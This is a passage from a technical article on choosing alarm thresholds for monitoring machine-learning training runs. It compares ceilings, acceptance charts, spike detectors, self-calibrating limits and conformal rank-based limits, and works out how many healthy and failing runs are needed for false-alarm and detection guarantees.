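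A ceiling is also sensitive to one unusual run. If a team had used the 3.7-billion-parameter model to set a ceiling for MMLU-Pro, the ceiling would have been about 28 points, and a later model could have permanently lost 25 points without triggering an alarm. Counting only drops that last for two evaluations would have excluded this one and allowed a much lower ceiling, but alarms would have come one evaluation later.

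A ceiling can also be defended as an engineering tolerance, with no false-alarm probability attached, if it is based on what the model needs to do. A ceiling set at the largest drift in four past runs reflects only what happened in those runs, and a model that lost six points might have been unfit for some uses.

### Acceptance charts state both

Industrial statistics has long had methods that tolerate drift while controlling false alarms. Some manufacturing processes vary much less than their specifications allow, so their averages can move without producing many bad parts. Modified control limits let the average move within an acceptable zone and add an allowance for noise only at the edge of that zone. Richard Freund's acceptance control chart, introduced in 1957, also includes a level that the chart should reliably reject.

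For a score that should not fall, let A be the lowest acceptable average, R the average to reject, and σ the standard deviation of one measurement. The limit is

c = A − z<sub>α</sub>σ

where z<sub>α</sub> is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. In the invented arithmetic example, the team tolerates a score of 60 or more, and σ is about 1.83. With z<sub>α</sub> = 3, the limit is 54.5. A model whose true average is 60 falls below it with probability 0.00135 at each check, and a better model does so less often. If the errors are independent, a model that stays at 60 for 100 checks has about a 13% chance of a false alarm.

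Detection has a price here as well. A single check gives a 90% chance of an alarm only once the average is down to about 52.2. If the team wants that chance at an average of R = 55, it can average k checks, where

k ≥ ((z<sub>α</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)σ / (A − R))²

With z<sub>β</sub> = 1.28 for a 10% chance of a miss, this gives 2.4, so three checks are enough.

The acceptance chart keeps drift and noise separate. The team sets A by deciding how much drift is tolerable and estimates σ from data. A ceiling based on the largest observed movement combines the two, since a six-point drop might be three points of real decline and three of measurement noise. If the team later switches to a shorter test, the noise grows and the old ceiling is too low, even though the models behave as before.

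### The rate a ceiling has if runs are exchangeable

A ceiling set from completed runs does have a false-alarm rate, provided that a new non-failing run is exchangeable with the old ones. The derivation is short:

1. The n old runs and the new one give n + 1 values of M. Assume there are no ties.
2. Exchangeability means that each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to have the largest value.
3. The new run exceeds the ceiling exactly when it has the largest value, so the probability is 1/(n + 1).

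With four non-failing runs, the next non-failing run has a 20% chance of a false alarm. This result needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it allows for trends, correlation between checks and any number of checks, because M summarises a whole run. But the team did not choose the 20%, and few teams that describe their alarm as silent on every healthy run would expect the next healthy run to have a one-in-five chance of triggering it.

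The 20%, like an average ARL0, is an average over all the panels the team might have had, so a guarantee for one particular limit requires a confidence bound.

The same ceiling applies to every new run. With n old runs and m new ones, no new run crosses it when the largest of all n + m values belongs to an old run, which has probability n/(n + m). After four old runs, ten new healthy runs therefore have a 29% chance of producing no alarm, and on average two of them will cross the ceiling. If ten independent metrics each have a ceiling set from the same four runs, a new healthy run has about an 89% chance of crossing at least one.

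Exchangeability fails if the new run is longer, uses a different learning rate or trains a larger model. It can also fail if the chart measures each run's distance from the median curve of the old runs, because the old runs helped to determine that curve and the new run did not. The new run will then tend to be further from it, and its chance of an alarm can exceed 1/(n + 1).

### What a 10% margin buys

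Teams sometimes add a margin to the largest value. Kakati, for example, used 1.1 times the largest value in the control runs. The margin lowers the false-alarm rate by an amount that depends on the distribution of M. For exponential values on any scale, the chance that a new run exceeds 1.1 times the largest of n is the product of k/(k + 1.1) for k from 1 to n. The table shows the result for n = 4, along with some cases for normally distributed values.

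| Distribution of the per-run maximum | Limit at the largest of four | Limit at 1.1 times the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 20% | 17.6% |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 20% | about 18.5% |
| Normal, mean 10, standard deviation 1 | 20% | about 4.4% |
| Normal, mean 30, standard deviation 1 | 20% | less than 0.1% |

The three normal cases have the same spread and differ only in how far their values are from zero. Adding a constant to every measurement therefore alters how large a change the margin allows, even though the runs are the same. For Tran and Dang's pretraining losses, a 10% margin would be about 0.35, more than 20 times the largest listed difference between their two reference runs, so it would let a very large fault pass.

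A margin measured in units of the spread between runs avoids the zero-point problem. Its false-alarm rate is still unknown without an assumption about the tail of the distribution, and four runs give almost no information about the tail.

### Spike detectors without a per-run rate

Some limits routinely used on large training runs are rules for detecting spikes. *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.stability_monitor*, from the OLMo-core library for training language models, applies one such rule to the loss and the gradient norm. It flags a value more than six standard deviations above the mean, both calculated from the previous 128 values. It also records the share of steps with a spike, both over the last 10,000 steps and since the start. This share isn't a false-alarm rate, because it also counts real instability.

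With a limit of six standard deviations above the baseline mean, the chance of a false alarm during a run can be anywhere from near zero to near one, depending on how the values are distributed. If they are independent and normal, the limit gives about one false flag in 80 million checks, allowing for the error in a 128-value baseline, or about a 1% chance of a false flag in a run of a million steps. For other distributions, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that no more than 1/37 of values, or 2.7%, lie that far above the true mean, which could mean 27,000 false flags in a million steps.

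The moving window has two further effects. First, after a spike of 20 standard deviations is checked, it enters the window and raises the limit from six to about 12 of the original standard deviations above the mean for the next 128 steps. Second, a steady rise cannot trigger the rule by itself, however steep it is. In a straight-line rise, each new value is 64.5 steps' worth of increase above the window's mean, but the window's standard deviation is about 37 steps' worth, so the new value is only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. OLMo-core's rule therefore allows steady drift of any size, which is acceptable for a spike detector but not for the only alarm on a run.

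*K2-V2* uses a different rule to decide when to restart training. Its detector triggers only when every loss in a window exceeds a floor and the largest exceeds a higher threshold. The floor screens out brief spikes, and the higher threshold screens out a loss that is slightly raised but stable. A looser version of the rule sends a notification, and a stricter one returns the run to its last checkpoint. The reasoning is similar to that behind an acceptance chart. The K2 Team tolerated narrow spikes, which often correct themselves, but rolled back the run after wide ones because it had seen them sometimes hurt performance on later tests. The team did not assign a false-alarm probability to either threshold.

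For *K2-Horizon*, the restart rule required ten consecutive losses above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. The notification rule used five steps and thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. The team warns that these absolute thresholds need retuning if the range of the loss shifts. The largest model's loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the first phase of pretraining, rose to an average of 1.10 just after a change of data, and was still at 0.98 at the end of the second phase. With the same thresholds, ordinary losses in the second phase would often have exceeded the lower threshold of each rule, and the notification rule would have kept firing during normal training.

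After training, the team also counted spikes with a robust z-score, which is the loss minus its rolling median, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. The divisor estimates the standard deviation and is hard for a few extreme values to distort. A spike episode begins when z exceeds 5. If losses were independent and normally distributed, z would exceed 5 on average about 0.3 times in 1.1 million steps. The runs of that length that the team calls stable had 30, 100 and 225 episodes on the path that led to the final model. If a run that produces a usable model counts as not failing, the per-run false-alarm rate of "z > 5" was 100%, because every one of these runs crossed the limit.

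The team sometimes rewound these runs, so the counts do not show how the spikes would have developed without intervention. The run with 225 episodes is the most informative. The team rolled it back more than 250 steps only once, so nearly all of its spikes must have been survivable.

### A limit placed in a gap

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) includes data from both healthy and failing runs of image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause a wrong answer. A fast form of this training computes each attack in a single step. Partway through a run, the model can suddenly lose its resistance to stronger, multi-step attacks while still resisting single-step ones. In one run, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data).

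Pan's guard measures accuracy under the ten-step attack on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. It charts the gap between the best accuracy so far and the current accuracy. If the gap exceeds 8 percentage points, the guard replaces the model's weights with a running average of its recent weights, because the averaged model usually stays resistant for longer.

Over 600 epochs of healthy training, the gap never exceeded 6.5 points. In every collapse Pan had observed, it was at least 9.6 points at the first abnormal epoch. Pan set the limit at 8 points, near the middle of this range, and concluded that it never fires on healthy runs and always catches the first abnormal epoch. This is certain only for the runs used to set the limit. Runs last 100 epochs, so 600 healthy epochs are equivalent to six runs. If they came from six complete, exchangeable runs, the next healthy run would have a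 1/7 chance (14%) of exceeding 6.5 points. Its chance of exceeding 8 points would be lower by an unknown amount. The next collapse could also begin with a gap smaller than 9.6 points.

The experiments show that the exact limit matters. On one random seed, Pan compared limits of 8 and 10 points, and the two runs were identical for the first 18 epochs. With a limit of 8, the guard caught the first abnormal epoch, and the model finished with 50.6% accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks. With a limit of 10, the guard acted one epoch later, when the running average was already damaged, and the model finished at 7.9%.

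False alarms, by contrast, do little harm. With a limit of 3 points, the guard made between two and five unnecessary resets in each of three runs, which still finished at 49.9% to 50.5%. Four runs with a limit of 5 finished at 50.4% to 50.7%, and four with a limit of 8 finished at 50.2% to 50.6%. Since a missed collapse ruins the model, these results favour setting the limit on the healthy side of the gap's midpoint.

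None of the four guarded runs collapsed, although Pan notes that this is consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. In another run, accuracy on the test images under a 50-step attack fell to 25.6%. No limit on held-out accuracy could have detected this failure, because accuracy on the held-out images stayed near 59% to the end of training.

### A controlled rate that absorbs faults

A self-calibrating monitor does the opposite of a ceiling: it fixes how often alarms occur and lets the limit go wherever it must. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a simple version. At each check, the monitor compares a score s<sub>t</sub>, for which high values are bad, with a limit q<sub>t</sub>. It sets e<sub>t</sub> = 1 if s<sub>t</sub> > q<sub>t</sub> and e<sub>t</sub> = 0 otherwise, and updates the limit by

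q<sub>t+1</sub> = q<sub>t</sub> + η(e<sub>t</sub> − α)

Here α is the target alarm rate and η controls how fast the limit adapts. An alarm raises the limit by η(1 − α), and a check without one lowers it by ηα. Adding up the updates over T checks gives

(average of e<sub>t</sub>) − α = (q<sub>T+1</sub> − q<sub>1</sub>) / (ηT)

As long as the limit stays within a bounded range, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, so the long-run alarm rate is α. This result does not depend on the process being healthy, so the alarm rate will be α even when there is a fault. The rate is also per check. With α = 0.1, a run of 200 checks has about 20 alarms, so an operator has to look for an unusual number of them.

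The same equation gives the number of extra alarms a fault can cause. If the scores jump permanently by δ, the limit eventually rises by δ too. Each extra alarm raises it by η, so there are about δ/η extra alarms, however long the fault lasts. With η = 0.05 and a jump of two standard deviations, there are about 40 extra alarms before the rate returns to normal. Atarmla proves that the total is always within one alarm of δ/η for independent noise, and simulations matched this result.

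A gradual fault is harder to notice. If the scores rise by c per check, the limit must also rise by c per check on average to keep up, which requires an alarm rate of α + c/η. This rate depends on the speed of the fault, not its accumulated size. Suppose the training loss worsens by 0.0005 standard deviations per step for 20,000 steps. By the end it is 10 standard deviations worse, but the alarm rate has only been 11% instead of 10%. If the fault is faster than η(1 − α) per check, the limit cannot keep up, and eventually almost every check raises an alarm.

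An operator can detect smaller drifts from the alarm rate by accounting for how little it varies. Each alarm raises the limit and makes the next alarm less likely, so the number of alarms varies less than it would if they were independent. Over 800 checks with α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the alarm rate has a standard deviation of 0.004, whereas the usual binomial formula gives 0.0106. In simulations of a drift that raised the alarm rate by 1.2 percentage points, a detector using the correct standard deviation caught the drift in all 40 runs, while one using the binomial value caught it in none. Neither detector raised a false alarm on matching healthy data.

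Atarmla's other main result applies to ceilings as well as to self-calibrating limits. Suppose a team tolerates drifts of up to five points in either direction and limits the false-alarm probability for all of them. If a run would have drifted up by five points but a fault lowers it by ten, it ends five points below its baseline, and its measurements look exactly like those of a healthy run that drifted down by five. The team has limited the alarm probability for that harmless drift, so the same limit applies to the fault, whatever test the team uses.

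In general, if D is the set of tolerated drifts, any fault that equals the difference between two members of D can go undetected in this way. If D contains all drifts up to a certain speed, this includes all faults up to twice that speed. Atarmla calls the set of such differences "blind", but its proof covers the worst case. The ten-point fault goes undetected only if the run would otherwise have improved by about five points. If the run would have stayed level, the team sees a ten-point fall, which is outside the tolerated range and may well be detectable. A five-point fault in a level run stays inside the range, so it cannot be detected.

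A fixed reference would stop the limit from following a fault, but Atarmla points out that every shift would then count as abnormal. Ceilings were meant to solve this problem. A smaller η makes slow faults easier to see but leaves the limit wrong for longer after a legitimate change.

### Why one benchmark recommended no threshold

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a CUSUM on models that predict patients' risk of disease. They monitored the gap in error rates between two insurance groups, using synthetic patients so that they knew when the gap changed. They tested 16 diseases with three random seeds each, for a total of 48 runs. Each 40-window run began with a baseline of eight windows of 1,200 patients, followed by 12 healthy windows before the change. They set the CUSUM limit at 4, 6 or 8 times the baseline standard deviation, with a minimum of 0.15.

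| Limit | Changes detected, of 48 | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm | ARL0, in windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 41 | 59 | 11 | 10 |
| 6σ | 40 | 27 | 5 | 21 |
| 8σ | 38 | 11 | 3 | 52 |

The ARL0 figures match the total number of healthy windows (576) divided by the number of false alarms. They predict the per-run false-alarm rate poorly. With an ARL0 of 21, the geometric approximation predicts that about 44% of runs will have a false alarm within 12 windows, but only 10% did, because the 27 false alarms were concentrated in five runs.

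All five of those runs used the same seed, which had lower and more variable baseline means. Seven of the eight changes missed at 6σ came from another seed, which had the noisiest baselines and therefore the highest limits. One would expect such differences with so short a baseline. The standard deviation was about 0.05, so the mean of eight independent windows has a typical error of about 0.018, more than three times the CUSUM's allowance of 0.005. If the baseline mean is too low by twice that error, each healthy window adds about 0.03 to the total, enough to reach the average 6σ limit of 0.31 in about ten windows.

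Roy and colleagues recommend none of the three thresholds. They argue that a principled choice requires a target false-alarm rate fixed in advance and calibrated on healthy data from the population where the monitor will run, with recalibration when that population changes. Their benchmark had no such target, so the table shows the trade-off without establishing which row to choose. Three seeds are also too few to estimate how often a new population would behave like the one with false alarms or the one with misses. A target rate would not remove that variation if every new stream still had only eight baseline windows.

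## How many non-failing runs a guarantee needs

Roy and colleagues asked for a target false-alarm rate fixed in advance. A team can meet such a target for whole training runs if it has enough completed healthy runs. A short calculation from conformal prediction gives the number needed. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered this framework in the 1990s to attach error rates to predictions without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution.

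### Why the run is the unit

A pretraining run may log thousands of loss values, but together they count as only one observation of healthy training when estimating the per-run false-alarm rate. The values share a random seed, a data order and a configuration, and an oddity in any of these can affect every check in the run. More checks of the same run cannot show how much healthy runs differ from one another.

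Correlated data is also a problem in robotics. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored a two-armed robot that plugs in cables. They note that successive moments of one attempt are correlated and so not exchangeable, whereas whole attempts may be. They therefore smooth the anomaly score and keep only its largest value from each attempt. Ignoring the correlation can cause more false alarms than intended. On turbofan-engine data, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) found in *ConfGuard* that limits calibrated window by window for a 5% false-alarm rate flagged up to 14.0% of healthy windows, while calibration on whole engine histories kept the share below 5%.

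Whether two runs count as separate depends on what they share with the run to be monitored. Ten runs continued from the same checkpoint sample the training after that checkpoint ten times, but the training before it only once. They are therefore a sound panel for monitoring an eleventh continuation of that checkpoint, but a poor one for a run that starts from scratch.

### Setting the limit by rank

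The method needs a validation panel, which here is a set of n completed non-failing runs, and a target per-run false-alarm rate α.

1. Fix the chart statistic and the schedule of checks before looking at the panel.
2. For each panel run i, record M<sub>i</sub>, the largest value that the statistic reaches at any check.
3. Sort the n values from smallest to largest.
4. Use the value of rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the limit c, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
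5. In the new run, raise an alarm as soon as the statistic exceeds c.

Suppose the largest drops in arithmetic score in nine healthy runs were 1.5, 2.0, 2.2, 2.7, 3.1, 3.4, 3.8, 4.6 and 6.0 points. For α = 20%, the rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the limit is the eighth-smallest drop, 4.6 points. One of the nine runs exceeds this limit, which cannot happen with a ceiling.

The proof that the false-alarm rate is at most α rests on what Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, call the quantile lemma:

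1. The new run raises an alarm at some check exactly when its own maximum, M<sub>n+1</sub>, exceeds c.
2. Assume there are no ties. Since c is the k-th smallest panel value, M<sub>n+1</sub> exceeds it exactly when at least k panel values are smaller than M<sub>n+1</sub>. In other words, the new run ranks k + 1 or higher among all n + 1 runs.
3. If the runs are exchangeable, the new run is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks.
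4. Of these ranks, n + 1 − k lead to an alarm. The probability is therefore (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is at most α because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α).

Ties can only lower the probability, because an alarm requires a value strictly above the limit. The ceiling set at the largest panel value is the case k = n, which has a rate of 1/(n + 1).

The limit is finite only if k is no larger than n, which requires

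n ≥ 1/α − 1

A guaranteed false-alarm rate of 5% requires at least 19 non-failing runs, and 1% requires at least 99. With 18 runs and a 5% target, the formula sets the limit at the 19th smallest of 18 values, which does not exist. Only an infinite limit then keeps the guarantee, so the chart never raises an alarm.

For a 5% target, panels of 19, 39 or 59 runs give a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, and sizes in between give a lower rate than the team asked for. With 38 runs, the limit is still the largest value in the panel, and the actual rate is 1/39, or 2.6%. With 39 runs, the limit becomes the second-largest value, and the rate returns to 2/40, or 5%.

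### One calibration per run or one per check

Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared this method with two alternatives in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, using far more data than a set of training runs could provide. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps (18 in this study). Such models sometimes reproduce an image from their training data, and the team wanted an alarm before the last step. Each generated image corresponds to a training run, and each denoising step to a check. At each step, a small neural network estimated the probability that the image would end up as a copy. The team trained this network on separate images and froze it before setting any limit.

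Fixed-time calibration picks one step in advance and applies the rank formula to the panel's scores at that step. It also needs only 19 healthy examples for a 5% false-alarm rate, but it checks the run only once, so it cannot raise an alarm before the chosen step. A team that compares only a training run's final checkpoint with past final checkpoints is using this method, and can detect a problem only after spending the compute for the whole run.

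Per-check Bonferroni calibration gives each of the T checks its own limit at level α/T. Whole-run calibration uses the maximum, as above. The table gives results for both methods at a 5% target. The noise level falls from 80 at the first step to 0.002 at the last, so a higher noise level means an earlier decision.

| Measurement fed to the network | Calibration | False alarms | Copies detected | Mean noise level at decision |
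|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of the model's output | Per check | 2.1% | 99.4% | 5.33 |
| Sharpness of the model's output | Whole run | 4.4% | 99.8% | 5.41 |
| Spikiness of an internal layer | Per check | 1.7% | 99.4% | 4.90 |
| Spikiness of an internal layer | Whole run | 5.0% | 99.6% | 7.68 |

Both methods kept to the target and found nearly every copy. Bonferroni calibration produced fewer than half of the permitted false alarms, because scores at neighbouring steps tend to cross their limits together. Its limits were therefore higher than necessary, so its alarms came later, and much later for the spikiness measurement.

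For training runs, the larger difference is the number of healthy runs each method needs. A finite Bonferroni limit requires at least T/α − 1 healthy examples, where T is the number of steps checked. With 18 steps and α = 5%, that is 359, slightly fewer than the 383 Jing and colleagues had. At the same α, Tran and Dang's run, with 75 checks, would require 1,499 healthy runs, and a run with 200 checks would require 3,999. Whole-run calibration needs 19 regardless of the number of checks.

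Whole-run calibration applies a single limit at every check. If a metric is noisy during the learning-rate warm-up and quiet afterwards, nearly every run reaches its maximum in the warm-up, and the limit is far too high for the rest of training. Unlike the network's estimated probabilities, a training loss is not on a common scale at every step. Standardizing it against the mean and spread of reference runs at the same step mostly fixes this. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, describe an equivalent method for robots that uses a band whose centre follows the average successful attempt and whose width follows the local spread. A single rank calculation on whole attempts then sets how wide the entire band is.

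### An average over panels

The 5% in the rank method, like a ceiling's 1/(n + 1), is an average over panels. As *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) makes explicit, the probability is not conditional on the panel already observed. For a panel of 19 runs with the largest value as the limit, the differences between teams are easy to calculate. Assume the runs are independent draws from one distribution, which is slightly stronger than exchangeability. Let q be the level that exactly 5% of healthy runs exceed. The limit's true false-alarm rate is above 5% if the limit lies below q, and this happens when all 19 panel runs stay below q. Each does so with probability 0.95, so the probability is

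0.95<sup>19</sup> ≈ 0.38

More than a third of teams that follow the procedure correctly will have a per-run false-alarm rate above their 5% target, and about one in seven (0.9<sup>19</sup> ≈ 0.135) will have a rate above 10%. The average across all teams is still 5% because half of them will have a rate below 3.6%.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) states the standard result that, for a limit set at any rank k, the proportion of new cases within the limit has a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains, the usual guarantee controls only the mean of that distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a team gets a panel whose limit covers too few new cases. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small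 Datasets*, argue that this makes the average much less useful when the calibration set is small, and they replace it with a guarantee about the single limit in use.

With a larger panel of runs, the true false-alarm rate tends to exceed the target by less, but not less often. With 99 runs and a 5% target, the limit is the 95th smallest value. The chance that the true rate is above 5% is about 44%, higher than with 19 runs, but the chance that it is above 10% falls to about 2.5%.

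Ward and colleagues used even fewer examples, setting limits from 7 normal attempts and testing them on 7 others, over 32 random splits. They wanted 85% of normal attempts to raise no alarm. For that target, the rank formula sets the limit at the largest of the seven values. On average, 87.5% of normal test attempts should then stay below the limit, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points between splits. Their best monitor averaged 87.9%, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

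That agreement may be partly luck. Under exchangeability, every score should get the same 87.5%, even one made of random numbers, but their random baseline averaged 55.3%. They attribute mismatches with the 85% target to the small number of attempts, which can make the fitting and test halves differ. Such chance differences should largely average out over 32 splits, so I would look for a departure from the rank formula or a consistent difference between the fitting and test attempts.

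### A guarantee for the panel in hand

To be 95% confident that the limit's true rate is at most α, a team can require the calculation above to give no more than 5%. If the limit is the largest panel value, the condition is (1 − α)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, or

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

This gives 29 runs for a 10% rate, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%.

The formula extends to lower limits. If j panel runs lie above the limit, its true rate exceeds α only when at most j of the n runs exceed q, the level that a share α of healthy runs exceed. The condition becomes

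Σ<sub>i=0…j</sub> C(n, i) α<sup>i</sup> (1 − α)<sup>n−i</sup> ≤ 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs from n. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves this and shows that for continuous scores no smaller panel will do. He also derives it from the classical theory of tolerance regions, which for normal data gives the tolerance intervals used earlier to widen limits.

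The same inequality applies to a limit that the team fixed beforehand, such as a tolerance based on what the model has to do, with j now the number of alarms the limit raises on n healthy runs. The last three columns of the table therefore apply both to a limit set at the largest, second-largest or third-largest panel value and to a fixed limit that raises zero, one or two alarms.

| Per-run rate to guarantee | Runs needed, average guarantee | 95% confidence, j = 0 | 95% confidence, j = 1 | 95% confidence, j = 2 |
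|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Solving the inequality for the false-alarm rate shows that a few runs without alarms are weak evidence that the rate is low. If a fixed limit raises no alarm in n healthy runs, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate per run is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, which is about 15% for 19 runs and 53% for four. Pan's caveat about four guarded runs without a collapse is based on the same arithmetic.

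The team has to choose the row and column before it sees the results. Suppose a team plans 59 runs, sees one alarm, and then extends the panel to 93, hoping to see no more. A limit with a true alarm rate of 5% has a 4.8% chance of passing the original test and another 2.6% chance of passing through the extension, so the risk of approving a bad limit is about 7.5%, not 5%. A team that wants to allow one alarm should plan for 93 runs from the start.

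Podolinsky and colleagues tested both kinds of guarantee on robots controlled by a neural network. They split their simulated data in 14 ways, each with 66 to 90 successful attempts for calibration, and set limits for false-alarm targets between 10% and 50%. Limits set by the rank formula met their target on new attempts at familiar tasks in 57% to 71% of the splits. This roughly matches theory, which predicts that with 78 calibration successes, the middle of their range, the true false-alarm rate should be at or below a 10% target for about 67% of calibration sets and at or below a 50% target for about 55%.

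They also used Learn-then-Test, which applies binomial tests like the one above and aims for 90% confidence. On familiar tasks, every limit it produced met the target. However, for targets of 15% to 50%, it produced no limit in 4 to 7 of the 14 splits, because it also had to certify a detection rate and could not always do both. For planning a training run, I think having no limit is more useful than having one that misses its target a third of the time.

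### Designing a panel

A chart that compares each run with a reference curve needs separate runs for the curve and for the limit, because the runs used to make the curve are typically closer to it than a new run is. Suppose the curve is the average of five runs that vary independently, each with variance σ² at a given step. The difference from the curve then has variance 0.8σ² for one of those five runs and 1.2σ² for a new run. The new run's distances from the curve are typically 22% larger, so a limit set from the original five runs is too low.

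One fix is to compare each panel run with the average of the other four. The variance for panel runs is then 1.25σ², close to the new run's 1.2σ², but the symmetry is still not exact. Each panel run is compared with a curve averaged from four runs, while the new run is compared with one averaged from five and is not included in any other run's curve. Tibshirani and colleagues stress that the exact guarantee depends on treating all n + 1 cases alike. That would mean comparing every run, including the new one, with all the others, which is possible only after the new run has finished. In *Cross-conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) proposed a related scheme that divides the data into folds and scores each fold against the rest, and studied its validity by experiment.

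Estimating the curve from separate runs restores the exact result. Once the team has fixed the curve, every later run undergoes the same calculation, so the maxima are exchangeable if the runs are. A poor curve, such as one estimated from three runs, reduces sensitivity somewhat because its errors add to every distance, but it does not invalidate the false-alarm rate.

A design for a 5% per-run rate with 95% confidence might look like this:

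1. Write down the metric, the chart, the check schedule, the length of a run and the test for degradation. Decide also how to treat crashes and restarts.
2. Complete 10 healthy runs and compute the mean and standard deviation of the metric at each step.
3. Complete 59 more healthy runs, with the alarm recording but not stopping anything. Set the limit at the largest standardized value among them.
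4. Monitor new runs of the same kind with that curve and that limit, and change neither.

The total is 69 healthy runs, or 29 with only the average guarantee. Letting every run finish in step 3 matters because a run that the alarm stops early has no known outcome, and leaving such runs out would remove the highest values from the panel.

Protecting several future runs at once takes many more panel runs. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 20 new healthy runs to 5%, the average guarantee needs 19 × 20 = 380 panel runs. A guarantee with 95% confidence needs 1,169, because each run's false-alarm rate must then be no higher than about 0.26%.

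### Choosing among monitors

Most teams start with several candidate monitors. Combining eleven metrics with three CUSUM allowances gives 33 candidates, and a team will naturally prefer one that performed well on its panel.

Suppose all 33 candidates have fixed limits and a true false-alarm rate of 5% per run. Each has a 4.8% chance of raising no alarm on 59 healthy runs. If the candidates were independent, the chance that at least one raised no alarm would be about 81%. The chosen candidate's lack of alarms is then very weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the team selected it for having none.

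One solution is a fresh panel. The team uses whatever runs it has to choose a monitor, fixes the limit, and tests that one monitor on 59 new runs. The other is a Bonferroni correction across the candidates, so that the chance of any unacceptable monitor passing is at most 5%:

33 × (1 − α)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05

For α = 5%, this requires 127 runs without an alarm. The number grows slowly with the number of candidates: 1,000 candidates would need 194 runs. If the panel used for choosing has fewer than 68 runs, choosing first and then testing on 59 fresh runs takes fewer runs in total than a single corrected panel of 127.

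Choosing the limit for a single chart statistic needs no such correction, even though there are infinitely many possible limits. Raising a limit can only remove alarms, so the limits have a fixed order and the rank calculation already accounts for the choice. Different metrics or CUSUM allowances have no such order, so choosing among them does need the correction. A team can also avoid the correction by choosing its monitor using only failing runs. If those runs are independent of the non-failing panel, the panel is still fresh and 59 runs are enough.

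### What counts as a non-failing run

The guarantee applies to runs that would receive the same "non-failing" label as the panel, and that label depends on a horizon and a criterion. A team that judged runs by reward over 1,000 steps would have labelled Verma's search agent non-failing, although its held-out accuracy was already falling. The criterion also has to be separate from the monitor. If "non-failing" means "no large spikes in the loss", a spike detector will raise no alarms on the panel runs by definition.

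Discarding healthy runs that resemble failures does the most harm to the false-alarm bound. The scores of K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-parameter model, for example, fell sharply and then recovered, so under a criterion of lasting loss its run is non-failing and belongs in the panel. If the scores of 10% of healthy runs temporarily fall far enough to cross the limit, and a team removes all those runs from its panel, a nominal 5% limit has a real false-alarm rate of 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%.

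The opposite mistake, including a degraded run in the panel, is less serious for false alarms. If the monitor responds to that kind of degradation, the run will usually have a high maximum, which raises the limit and makes false alarms rarer but detection worse. When the limit is the largest value in the panel, a single mislabelled run can determine it. A panel of 93 with the limit at the second-largest value is more robust. When it is unclear whether a run is degraded, keeping it is safer than dropping it.

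Labeling only the clear cases can exclude most of the data. Jing and colleagues called an image a copy if its highest similarity to any training image was above 0.9, and original if it was below 0.5. Of 25,000 images, 2,881 were copies and 5,104 were original. They excluded the 17,015 in between and claimed no guarantee for them.

The exclusion is valid because the same rule applies to every image and the remaining originals are still exchangeable. But nobody knows an image's label while it is being generated. Of the images that were not clear copies, 77% were in the excluded group, so the 5% bound covers less than a quarter of the cases where an alarm might be unwarranted. If a training team set aside its ambiguous runs, its bound would likewise not cover such runs in deployment.

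Runs can also differ in unlabeled ways, such as model size or learning rate. The rank-based limits of Podolinsky and colleagues met their false-alarm target in at most 21% of splits when applied to tasks absent from calibration.

### Why failing runs are needed too

Everything so far uses only non-failing runs, which is enough for bounding false alarms. But a chart that never raises an alarm satisfies every bound in the table, so a team also needs evidence that its chart detects degradation in time to act.

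The binomial calculation also gives the number of failing runs needed to support a claimed detection rate. If the chart raises an alarm in time on five out of five failing runs, the team can be 95% confident that it detects more than half of such failures. The same confidence in a detection rate of at least 80% requires timely alarms on 14 out of 14 failing runs, and a rate of at least 90% requires 29 out of 29. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as a detection only if it comes by the time the robot's mistake becomes apparent. The same rule would suit training, with the alarm compared to the step at which degradation began.

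They require a limit to pass both tests, one on successful attempts and one on failed ones. This also gives a lower bound on the share of alarms that are real. If a proportion π of runs fail, the chart detects at least a proportion β of them in time, and the per-run false-alarm rate is at most α, that share is at least

πβ / (πβ + α(1 − π))

With the figures from the earlier example of 100 runs (π = 5%, β = 80% and α = 5%), the bound is 46%. Calculating it requires an estimate of π, which can change when the team changes its training recipe.

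Failing runs are harder to sample fairly than healthy ones. A team can produce them deliberately, for example by choosing a bad clip setting or including retrieved text in the loss, but the detection rate then applies to the team's chosen mix of faults. A chart that detects all 29 sudden divergences in a test may still miss a gradual decline in arithmetic ability.

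## What happened when alarms were tested on finished training runs

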